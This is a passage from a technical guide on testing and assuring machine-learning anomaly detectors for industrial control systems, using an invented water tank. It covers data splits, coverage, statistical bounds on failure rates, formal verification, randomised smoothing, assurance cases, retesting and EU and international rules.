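The split between training and test data should match how the plant will use the model. If the model will monitor new pumps, the test set should contain pumps that are not in the training data. If it will monitor the same pumps next year, the test set should come from a later period, with a gap long enough that no window crosses the boundary. Testers must also calculate averages, standard deviations and fill-in values from the training data alone.

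Published reviews give little help with these choices. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 surveys and comparisons of industrial security datasets. Only seven fully covered how to split the data, and only two fully covered how to set thresholds. None reported tests on a continuous stream of data.

### Attack types missing from the training data

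Some detectors are trained on labelled attacks as well as normal data. If the test contains the same types of attack, a high score may show only that the detector recognises those types. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested this on a gas-pipeline dataset with 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data of three published classifiers, then measured how much of that category each classifier still detected.

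When attack categories were omitted from training, a random forest's recall for malicious parameter commands fell from 97.8% to 2.2%, and a recurrent network's recall for malicious commands that changed the state of the equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. Both classifiers still caught almost all attacks in one omitted category, probably because those attacks used function codes that never occur in normal traffic and that also appeared in a category included in training.

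In a second experiment, Kus and colleagues trained each classifier on just one type of attack. A random forest trained on false pressure readings within the normal range also detected readings far outside it, but training on the extreme readings did not help it detect false readings within the range. A classifier trained on one type of attack can therefore miss another in the same category, so testers should leave individual types out of the training data as well as whole categories.

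A detector trained only on normal operation can still have a different form of this problem, because its designers may have chosen its settings by looking at known attacks. The test should include some attack types the designers have never seen.

Average results can also hide a kind of disturbance that a detector misses entirely. On the sodium facility, one of Blakely's detectors, which looked for sudden changes, perfectly separated four kinds of disturbance from normal data, with an AUC of 1.000. For a constant offset its AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing, because shifting every reading by the same amount leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) found that a classifier's F1 score on SWaT fell from 85.44% to 37.84% when it had to identify the kind of behaviour as well as separate attacks from normal operation. Some drop was inevitable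 because the second task is harder, but the single score had hidden large differences between the kinds.

### Questions to ask about someone else's test report

- **Recordings:** Do the attacks and the normal data come from the same recording? If not, can the detector tell the recordings apart before the first attack, and what is its AUC within the attack recording?
- **Split:** Did the testers keep whole events, time periods and machines on one side of the split, and calculate the scaling values from training data only?
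- **Threshold:** When did they fix it, on which data, and what alarm rate did it give in the test?
- **Alarm burden:** How many false alarms would operators get in a week, and for what share of attack-free time would the detector be in alarm?
- **Events:** Can one alarm count for several attacks, and how long after each attack began did the first alarm sound?
- **Attack types:** Does the report give a result for each type, including some that were absent from training, and did anyone confirm that the attacks were strong enough to be a fair test?
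- **Runs:** How many runs did the testers make, and does the report include the worst?
- **Baseline:** How did a very simple detector score on the same test?

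## What a given amount of testing can show

A supplier might report that the hypothetical plant's detector passed 10,000 tests with 98% coverage. The value of that evidence depends on what the 98% is a percentage of, how different the tests were and how they were chosen.

### Six kinds of coverage

*Coverage* is the share of a list that the tests have reached. For an industrial function, at least six lists are in use.

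| What testers count | Full coverage in the invented plant | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | A test for every harm in the hazard study | Nobody forgot a known harm | Harms that nobody listed |
| Plant states | All seven states in the catalogue | The function behaves correctly in those states | Changes from one state to another |
| Faults | Every fault on every sensor | No single fault of the tested size defeats the function | Other sizes, starting times and combinations |
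| Attacker capabilities | One attacker per PLC, and one who controls SCADA | The attacks tried at that level of access fail | Better attacks with the same access |
| Artifacts | One change to every file and setting | The plant notices a change to any of them | Tampering before the plant approved the files |
| The inside of the model | Every neuron active in at least one test | Very little | Whether the outputs were right |

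Testing every item on two lists separately does not test their combinations. If testers inject each of 320 sensor faults during normal running, then run the seven abnormal states with healthy sensors, they complete both lists in 327 runs but test none of the 2,240 combinations of a fault and an abnormal state. One of these is a frozen level gauge during a start-up, when the detector is allowed to abstain.

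### Counting combinations of faults

With 40 sensors and eight types of fault, there are 40 × 8 = 320 single faults. The number of combinations on two or three different sensors is

$$\binom{40}{2} \times 8^2 = 49{,}920 \qquad \binom{40}{3} \times 8^3 = 5{,}058{,}560$$

If a run on recorded data takes one second, testing the single faults takes about five minutes, the pairs 14 hours and the triples 59 days. Testing every pair on recorded data is therefore practical. In a closed-loop simulator, at one minute per run, the pairs take 35 days. These times assume one size for each fault. With three sizes, there are nine times as many pairs.

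A *combinatorial test set* needs far fewer runs because each run covers many pairs. Each sensor is either healthy or has one of the eight faults, which makes nine possible conditions. Any two sensors have 9 × 9 = 81 combinations, and a run can include only one of them, so covering all the pairs takes at least 81 runs.

For up to ten sensors, a plan with exactly 81 runs exists. Forty sensors need more, but 162 runs are enough:

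1. Sort the sensors into ten groups of four. For 81 runs, give all four sensors in a group the same condition, and vary the ten groups according to the ten-sensor plan. This covers every pair of sensors from different groups.
2. For another 81 runs, give the same condition to the first sensor in every group, and do likewise for the second, third and fourth sensors. Vary these four sets according to the plan. This covers every pair within a group.

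With about 36 of the 40 sensors faulty in an average run, almost any detector would raise an alarm, and the testers would credit it with detecting about 600 pairs of faults at once. Some of those pairs might go undetected if they occurred alone. For example, the volume check misses the combination of a frozen level gauge and an inlet flow meter that reads zero, but a third faulty sensor could set off the alarm and hide this failure, an effect called *masking*. Combinatorial sets work better for software settings, such as time-outs and ways of filling gaps, because any combination of settings can be realistic.

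Testers can reduce masking by limiting the number of faulty sensors in each run.

| Faulty sensors in a run | Pairs in a run | Fewest runs that could cover all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49,920 |
| 3 | 3 | 16,640 |
| 5 | 10 | 4,992 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,110 |

If a run with five faults gives a surprising result, the tester can repeat it five times, removing a different fault each time, to find the cause.

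A draft standard on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires testers to examine each disturbance separately where possible and then to test "meaningful combinations" rather than every combination. Testers decide which combinations are meaningful. In a plant, these would include faults with a shared cause and faults that disable each other's safeguards.

### What 300 passes support

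Coverage does not give a failure rate. To estimate one, testers draw situations at random from those the function will meet in use. Suppose the function fails in a fraction *p* of them. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

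The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The approximation is poor for small numbers of tests, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Independent tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. To support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers need about 30,000 passes with no failures.

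The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the plant relies on the function. Suppose that, twice a year, the invented plant's pump fails to stop. If the detector misses at most 1% of the resulting overflows, it misses at most one every 50 years on average, and the high-level switch may still stop that one. Three hundred tests could therefore be enough for this plant.

With one failure, testers need about 470 tests to support the same 1%. If they fix the fault, the count starts again from zero with newly drawn tests. Repeating only the failed test and reporting 300 passes would be invalid, because the fix may have introduced a new fault and the 299 earlier passes belong to a different version of the function. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the only way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the repaired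 software for a long time without a failure.

### Why the tests must match real use

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the tests come from the *operational profile*, the mix and frequency of conditions in real use. A mismatch can make the bound badly wrong.

Suppose the detector never misses an overflow in normal running but misses 20% of those during cleaning. Cleaning accounts for 30% of real overflows, because valves are in unusual positions, but only 1% of the tests. The detector therefore misses 6% of real overflows (0.30 × 0.20), but its chance of failing any one test is only 0.2% (0.01 × 0.20). The chance that it passes 300 tests in a row is 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55%, and the testers would then report an upper bound of 1% on a miss rate that is really 6%.

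If a plant has few recorded incidents, its testers may not know its operational profile. In that case, they can run 300 tests in each state, drawn from the conditions that occur within that state. For normal running and the seven abnormal states, this comes to 2,400 tests. If the failure rate in any one state were above 1%, the chance of passing all 2,400 would be below 5%. This result does not depend on how often each state occurs.

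Tests chosen because they look difficult are better than random tests at finding faults, but they do not give a failure rate. If a detector passes 300 unusually hard tests, its failure rate in real use is probably below 1%, but nobody can calculate how far below. Test reports should therefore count random and hand-picked tests separately.

The profile can also change after the tests. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser whose intended users are half men and half women. If 80% of the actual users are men, its performance can change even though no new kind of voice appears. In a water plant, a new housing estate could have a similar effect by making high demand more common.

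### Thousands of windows, four tests

An 80-minute overflow contains 4,741 overlapping windows of 60 seconds, but it counts as one test because the windows all share one pump, one starting level and one pattern of demand. If a detector flags every window, the formula supports only a failure rate below 95%. Entering 4,741 as the number of tests would wrongly give a rate below 0.07%.

The attack recording in ProvICS, the dataset from a simulated reactor, contains four attack campaigns with 32 attack events, which cover 128 windows of 60 seconds. A detector that caught everything would have a perfect score on 4, 32 or 128 cases, so how much the result shows depends heavily on the choice of unit.

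| What the tester counts as one test | Number | Apparent upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 128 | 2.3% |
| Attack event | 32 | 8.9% |
| Attack campaign | 4 | 53% |

Ozbek and colleagues treat each campaign as one independent unit. They count retraining with a new random seed as a repeat of the same test, because each new model faces the same attacks. By this standard, even a perfect result on ProvICS could not show that a detector catches more than about half of all new campaigns. Counting campaigns may be too strict if the attacks within one campaign differ widely. A cautious report gives the lower bound on the detection rate for each plausible choice of unit.

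If 300 simulated runs differ only in their sensor noise, they amount to 300 tests of how the detector handles noise but only one test of everything else. The tester should also vary the starting level, demand, pump speed, outlet position and time of the fault, each according to how it varies in the plant.

### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Random tests measure how often a function fails by chance, which can be far less often than it fails under attack. If one in a million combinations of false readings stops the detector from raising an alarm, 30,000 random tests have a 97% chance of missing every such combination. An attacker who finds one with a search program can use it every time, so the failure rate under attack is 100%.

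A hidden backdoor is an extreme case because its trigger may never occur in ordinary operation. For deliberate attacks, testers should report the attacker's access, the methods used and the number of search attempts instead of a failure rate. They should also include adaptive attacks designed against the plant's own defences. If a particular attack program succeeds in 0 of 300 randomly chosen situations, testers can report an upper bound of 1% on its success rate, but that bound does not apply to a better attack program.

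### Very low failure rates

Some software has to fail far less often than once in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

They asked how much failure-free running would show that software meets such a requirement. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the software, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

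$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Software that has run for one year without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another year without one. To establish a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch the software run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower as testing continues. In the test data of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 time units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. The total running time had to grow almost 12-fold for this estimate to grow less than fourfold. The faults that cause errors most often tend to appear first, so those left rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

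Two detectors that each miss 1% of overflows may both miss more than one overflow in 10,000, even if they share no sensors and separate teams built them. Littlewood and Strigini explain that both programs tend to fail in the situations that are harder to handle.

A supplier's record is only modest evidence that its next detector will meet its requirements. If all ten earlier detectors met theirs, and the buyer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new plant is much like the old ones.

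Faster computers have made long tests quicker to run. A series of 30,000 overflows of 80 minutes each takes more than four years in real time, but only 40 hours in a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the judging program marks every run as a pass, no number of passes can raise confidence above 99%. Testers can reduce this doubt by including a few runs that should fail.

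They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier work, which other authors had cited as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had proposed no such limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence and money available. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts part of their argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical tests of this kind for software at its strictest level, but recognises that they can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

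### Counting active neurons

Testers of ordinary software often measure which lines of code their tests have run, since a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never reaches. A neural network runs the same code for almost every input, so testers learn little from this measure. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test.

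*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures that researchers have since added. Suppose one neuron in the invented plant's detector simply follows the tank level, which stayed between 1.60 and 2.20 metres in the training data.

| Measure | What the tests must do for this neuron |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Exceed the threshold once, for example at 1.90 metres |
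| k-multisection coverage | Reach every section of the range from 1.60 to 2.20 metres |
| Boundary coverage | Go below 1.60 or above 2.20 metres |

One ordinary fill, with no overflow, satisfies the first two measures. An overflow would count towards the third, but so would an absurd reading of nine metres. None of the measures depends on whether the detector raised an alarm.

The argument for neuron coverage is that it can distinguish between sets of tests when code coverage cannot. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Ordinary tests therefore leave parts of a network inactive, but this result is not evidence that activating those parts reveals more faults.

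Later results on coverage were mostly unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion given in its title. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered attack programs to raise neuron coverage as well. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower set of answers.

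Newer measures may do better. One kind measures how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a version that checks whether a sign change in one neuron can by itself change the sign of another. Surprise adequacy measures how much each test differs from the training data, rather than looking at individual neurons. This seems closer to what a plant needs, since a start-up should count as more surprising than normal operation.

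Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, provide a tool that calculates six structural coverage measures. They tried it on networks for image recognition and autonomous vehicles, and it is unclear how far experience with images applies to plant sensors. An engineer can use low neuron coverage as a prompt to look for plant states missing from the tests, but high coverage is not a reason to stop testing.

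### What a proof about a model guarantees

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to check every input in a defined region, including untested ones. According to ISO/IEC (2023), it can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The method is easiest to follow on a tiny network. Suppose a simplified pump-scheduling function has one input *x*, the scaled demand for water, which always lies between 0 and 2. Its two neurons and its output are

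$$a = \max(0, x) \qquad b = \max(0, x-1) \qquad \text{stop level} = 2.10 + 0.20\,(a-b)$$

The engineers want to prove that the network never writes a stop level above 2.40 metres. A simple verifier calculates the range of each neuron and combines the ranges as if *a* and *b* could vary independently.

| Range of *x* | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Possible stop level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
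| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1.90 to 2.50 m | Inconclusive |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 2.10 to 2.30 m | Proved |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.20 to 2.40 m | Proved |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.20 to 2.40 m | Proved |

When the verifier treats the range as a whole, it allows for a stop level of 2.50 metres, although the true maximum is 2.30 metres. Reaching 2.50 metres would require a high *a* and a low *b* at the same time, which the network can never produce. Splitting the range into three parts makes the verifier's estimates tight enough for a proof.

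Splitting is also why large networks are hard to verify. Halving the range of each of 40 inputs gives 2⁴⁰ parts, about a trillion, and a detector that examines 60 seconds of readings has 2,400 inputs. Better verifiers calculate tighter ranges and split only where necessary, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case.

How useful a proof is depends on the region of inputs it covers. A proof that covers small changes to every reading, as in research on images, is useful against instrument noise but not against an attacker who has to hide 800 millimetres of water. A region that matched this attacker would include every valid value of the nine readings from the tank's PLC and keep the other 31 readings close to their recorded values. The verifier is much more likely to find a counterexample in that region, which would also be useful.

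A proof about one recorded moment does not extend to the next. If the property proved is only that the alarm stays the same, a detector that is consistently wrong can also satisfy it.

Sometimes the engineers can avoid verifying the model. If a short piece of code that runs after the model replaces any stop level above 2.40 metres with 2.20 metres, they only have to prove that this code works. The limit then holds for every model, including one with a backdoor.

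### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee for models that are too large for formal verification. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and uses the most common answer. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would give that answer, the answer cannot change unless someone moves the input by more than

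$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs.

The software can only estimate *p* by sampling, so the 3/*n* bound applies again. If 300 noisy copies all lead to an alarm, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. With noise of 0.25 standard deviations, *R* is then 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 standard deviations. If 30,000 copies all lead to an alarm, *R* rises only to 0.93 standard deviations.

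The same distance allows very different changes, depending on how many readings the attacker alters.

| What the attacker changes in a 60-second window | Largest change covered, on the scale of the tank gauge |
|---|---|
| The level, for one second | 116 mm |
| The level, for all 60 seconds | 15 mm |
| All 40 sensors, for all 60 seconds | 2.4 mm |

More noise gives a larger guaranteed distance but makes the model less accurate. The noise on the tank gauge would need a standard deviation of 344 millimetres to cover even a change of 800 millimetres to a single reading, and that would hide most of what the detector has to pick up. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed function, not to the original model without the noisy copies, so a plant that relies on the guarantee has to run the model 300 times for each decision.

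Smoothing also exists for models that output numbers. One of the hardening methods that Windmann and colleagues compared discards the most extreme predictions for the noisy copies of the input and averages the rest.

### ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers these methods. Part 2, published in August 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods. Its draft dates from December 2025, and by June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it as a final draft awaiting approval, so details may differ in the published standard.

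In the part 3 draft, ISO/IEC explain the difference by *soundness*. A sound method never classifies a false property as proved, but it may be inconclusive. Statistical methods are not sound, but they can search the whole input space and find counterexamples.

Before testers assess the model, the draft requires them to describe the intended conditions of use and the expected disturbances, and to set and justify the pass threshold. They can then measure how far performance drops or count how many tests fail. For example, the invented plant's team might decide beforehand that noise of 5 millimetres on the tank gauge may delay the overflow alarm by at most two minutes.

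Some of the draft's methods score the shape of the model's output or estimate the smallest change that would alter a decision. ISO/IEC advise using these scores to compare models, not to prove that one model is robust. A buyer should therefore be wary of a supplier who quotes such a score alone.

A function that acts repeatedly on its surroundings can reach a dangerous state through a long sequence of outputs that random sampling may miss. ISO/IEC recommend statistical methods for testing such functions only if the range of possible outputs is small and the testers try enough sequences. The pump-scheduling function might qualify because it writes one number, but a function that controls dozens of valves probably would not.

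### Proofs about the code around the model

Most of an industrial function is ordinary software that reads files, fills gaps, compares scores with thresholds and limits setpoints. Proofs about such software used to take experts years, but they are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

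According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude took the libraries' existing tests, which feed in large numbers of generated inputs, and turned them into mathematical statements. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a new proof.

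Some of these bugs had escaped ordinary testing for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A random test program is very unlikely to create those conditions. Another was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantees hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. They cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. A plant that runs the same library on another type of processor would need new proofs because the compiled code is different.

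For the invented plant, the best candidates for proof are the code that loads model files, the code that fills gaps and the limit on the stop level. If engineers prove that the loader cannot crash, an attacker cannot switch off the detector by crashing the loader with a damaged file, but the proof does not show that the model in the file can recognise an overflow.

Littlewood and Strigini described two problems with proofs in 1993. A proof can contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Automatic checkers such as Rocq have greatly reduced the first problem, but the second remains. For example, a proof that the stop level never exceeds 2.40 metres assumes that the gauge measures from the bottom of the tank. If a technician refits the gauge 100 millimetres too high, so that it reads 100 millimetres too low, the proof is still correct,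 but the water can reach 2.50 metres before the pump receives the command to stop.

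## Writing the claim, meeting the rules and testing again

Test results, like the proof about the stop level, hold only under certain conditions. A written claim should include these conditions so that the plant's staff know when they can rely on the function and when they have to test it again.

### From test results to a claim

Suppose the supplier of the invented plant's detector writes:

> Our AI detector is robust to sensor faults and cyberattacks and catches 99% of tank overflows.

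The 99% comes from 300 simulated overflows during normal running, with no attacker involved. The detector caught all of them. "Robust" means little without a fault size or an attacker model, and "our AI detector" could refer to any version. The opposite mistake is to write something too vague for any later event to disprove, such as "testing found no significant problems".

A corrected claim could read:

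> The testers used version 4.2 of the overflow detector, with the volume check, thresholds and scaling values in the signed manifest of 3 August 2026. To pass, it had to raise an alarm within 40 minutes of the true level rising above 2.20 metres. In the process simulator, it passed in all 300 overflows drawn at random from normal running, each with a stuck or drifting level gauge. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate in these conditions is 1%. It also passed all 30 repeats on the hardware rig. In another 60 simulated overflows, an attacker knew the detector and controlled the tank's PLC. The best of three attack methods, with up to 10,000 search attempts per overflow, made the detector fail in 41. A better attack could make it fail more often. In 13 weeks of passive running, the detector raised six false alarms. The 95% upper bound is 0.9 a week, below the limit of one. The tests did not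 cover start-ups, cleaning, severe frost, an attacker who controls SCADA, or tampering before the supplier signed the files.

The corrected claim is less flattering but much more useful, because operators learn from it that they can't rely on the detector against someone who has taken over the tank's PLC.

The limit on false alarms needs a margin for chance, just as the miss rate does. If false alarms arrive independently, the upper bound is the average rate at which six or fewer in 13 weeks would have only a 5% probability. That rate is 11.8 in 13 weeks, or 0.9 a week. Nine false alarms would give an observed rate of 0.7 a week, which would look acceptable, but the upper bound would be 1.2 a week, so the team could not claim to have met the limit.

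### An assurance case for the tank

The claim covers the detector, but the plant's operators want to know whether the tank will overflow. An *assurance case* connects the two. It is a written argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and records the reasons to doubt it.

The main claim here is that operators will stop an overflow caused by a faulty gauge during normal running. An alarm within 40 minutes and a response within 25 would leave 15 minutes before the water reaches the rim. This argument holds only if all four claims in the table are true.

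| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds within 40 minutes | 300 simulated overflows | The real tank may fill faster than the simulated one |
| An operator closes the valve within 25 minutes | Timed drills | Every drill took place during the day |
| Operators act on the alarm | Few false alarms in 13 weeks | In passive running, alarms went only to a log |
| The plant runs the version that the team tested | Signed manifest and known-answer test | Someone could later edit the threshold in the SCADA database |

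The team then has to answer each doubt, change the plant or narrow the claim. Suppose recorded levels show that the level in the real tank rises 30 millimetres more in 40 minutes than in the simulated one. This cuts the time allowed for the alarm to about 37 minutes. The slowest alarm in the 300 runs came at minute 34, so the claim still holds.

A night drill takes 33 minutes instead of 25. The water can rise 330 millimetres in that time, so the latest safe level for the alarm is 3.00 − 0.33 − 0.15 = 2.52 metres. The water reaches that level after 32 minutes, so the alarm at minute 34 would be too late. The main claim is therefore false at night, even though the detector passed every fault test. The plant could install a valve that operators can close from the control room, or limit the claim to the day shift until it does.

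The people who built or tested the function will find it hard to think of such doubts, so someone from another team should write that column, preferably with an operator.

### Which changes call for which tests

A change invalidates the parts of the claim that depend on what changed. The table gives a minimum set of retests for the invented plant.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
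|---|---|---|
| New type of level gauge | Noise, delays and the ways the gauge fails | Known-answer test from the raw signal; all faults on that gauge; passive running |
| Recalibration | The match between current readings and training data | Scores on steady running before and after; gauge faults if the correction is larger than any error tested |
| Retraining | Anything the model learned | All fault and attack tests, with newly drawn overflows; the checks for poisoned data |
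| Model conversion or compression | Outputs close to the threshold and in rare states | Known-answer test; the overflows with the latest alarms |
| Process change, such as a larger pump | The time limit, the simulator and the mix of conditions | New calculation of the pass criterion, then all simulator tests |
| New attack method | The attack results | The new method at every level of access in the attacker model |
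| Incident or near miss | Possibly everything | Check of all files; replay of the recorded event; a search for similar cases |

The process change is easy to underestimate because nobody changes the model. If a new pump delivers 45 cubic metres an hour instead of 30, the level rises by 15 millimetres a minute. It rises 375 millimetres during the operator's 25 minutes, so the alarm must sound before the level reaches 2.475 metres. That leaves the detector 18 minutes to raise the alarm instead of 40.

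Recalibration that makes a gauge more accurate can still cause trouble for a model trained on the earlier readings. If the tank gauge read 40 millimetres too high while the plant collected the training data, correcting it shifts every later reading by 0.2 standard deviations relative to that data.

A new attack method can make a claim out of date even when the plant hasn't changed. Kravchik and Shabtai's reassuring result on poisoning held for only a year, until they and Biggio published stronger attacks. Every claim should therefore have a review date. Suppliers may also discover problems before their customers do, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise AI vendors to tell owners of any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

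Automated tests are quick to repeat, since a fast simulator can rerun all 300 overflows in under half an hour. Drills and passive running take much longer, so the plant should decide beforehand which changes require them.

### What monitoring adds

Monitoring shows how the function behaves in conditions the testers did not think of. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and watch for drift. In their example, a separate statistical check tests a maintenance model's downtime predictions for outliers.

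In the invented plant, operators can count false alarms directly. If these average one a week, four or more in the same week would happen by chance about once a year. A second such week within a month or two is therefore a good reason to investigate.

Monitoring is much slower to reveal missed overflows. Suppose the pump fails to stop twice a year and the detector misses 20% of the resulting overflows. The detector would have a 64% chance of catching both in the first year. The plant would need about seven years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss, so a shorter record with no misses could be misleading.

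The plant can make up for some of this by staging tests. Once a month, engineers could falsify the level reading in the copy of the data that goes to the detector and check that the alarm reaches the control room. They should vary the day and the shift, and agree on a way to tell operators at once if a real alarm coincides with the test.

Software can also check whether the plant is still within the conditions of the claim. If the tests covered outflows of up to 25 cubic metres an hour and a hot summer pushes the outflow to 28, the software can warn that the test results no longer apply. Engineers can then test the new range before the detector makes an obvious mistake. The check should also cover gauge noise and operating mode.

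False readings that mislead the detector can also mislead a monitor that uses them, so the plant still needs occasional manual level measurements.

### What the rules ask for

As of December 2026, none of the laws and published standards below sets a pass level for a function like the tank detector. Some require resistance to attack, but the plant or its supplier has to choose most of the tests.

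On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025) announced voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners. It recommends regular red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and threat models that include adversarial inputs and data poisoning. It gives no attack methods or pass levels. The agencies list a lack of OT-oriented AI standards as a problem, because current international standards mostly suit office and business IT.

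Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and to outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines in advance. These articles give providers strong reason to run adversarial tests, but they don't prescribe any.

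High-risk systems include safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, narrows the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The overflow detector probably qualifies. A pump-scheduling function sold only to save energy might also qualify, because a wrong stop level could flood the site.

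The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in such listed uses. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. If a supplier sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter to a town that runs its own waterworks. Other buyers could receive a detector in 2029 that never had to meet Article 15, so they should put their test requirements in the contract.

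*Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (CEN/CLC), is a draft standard meant to add detail to Article 15. The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of public comments, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The draft has sections on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, events that trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. Its testing requirements take up about three pages in total, which leaves little room for detailed methods.

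One of the draft standard's definitions also suits images better than plants. It describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude an attack that changes the tank level by 800 millimetres. The draft's broader definition of model evasion covers this attack, so a plant that uses the standard should base its tests on that definition.

The **EU Machinery Regulation** applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products such as robots and packaging machines. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, but contains no test methods for machine-learning models. The European Union has exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's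 *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that there are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. Until there are, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

The **IEC 62443** series of standards is the usual basis for OT security. Part 4-1 requires suppliers to test their products for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. It doesn't describe how to search for readings that mislead a model. BSI's *Security for industrial automation and control systems. Part 4-1* (2026) lists a draft amendment to that part. In December 2025, the International Society of Automation (ISA) added a report on how owners can develop and validate a plant's whole protection scheme.

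ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains the most direct requirement among the published standards covered here. Developers and operators "shall" ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Developers must test a system before release, and operators must test it before deployment. The standard only recommends using independent testers and retesting after each major update, and it does not define "major". It also does not specify how strong the test attacks must be or what result counts as a pass.

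The European standards body ETSI had earlier published a separate list of testing techniques, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024). It covers adversarial attacks, mutation testing and differential testing, which compares how different systems respond to the same input. A supplier that claims to meet the baseline should be able to name the techniques it used.

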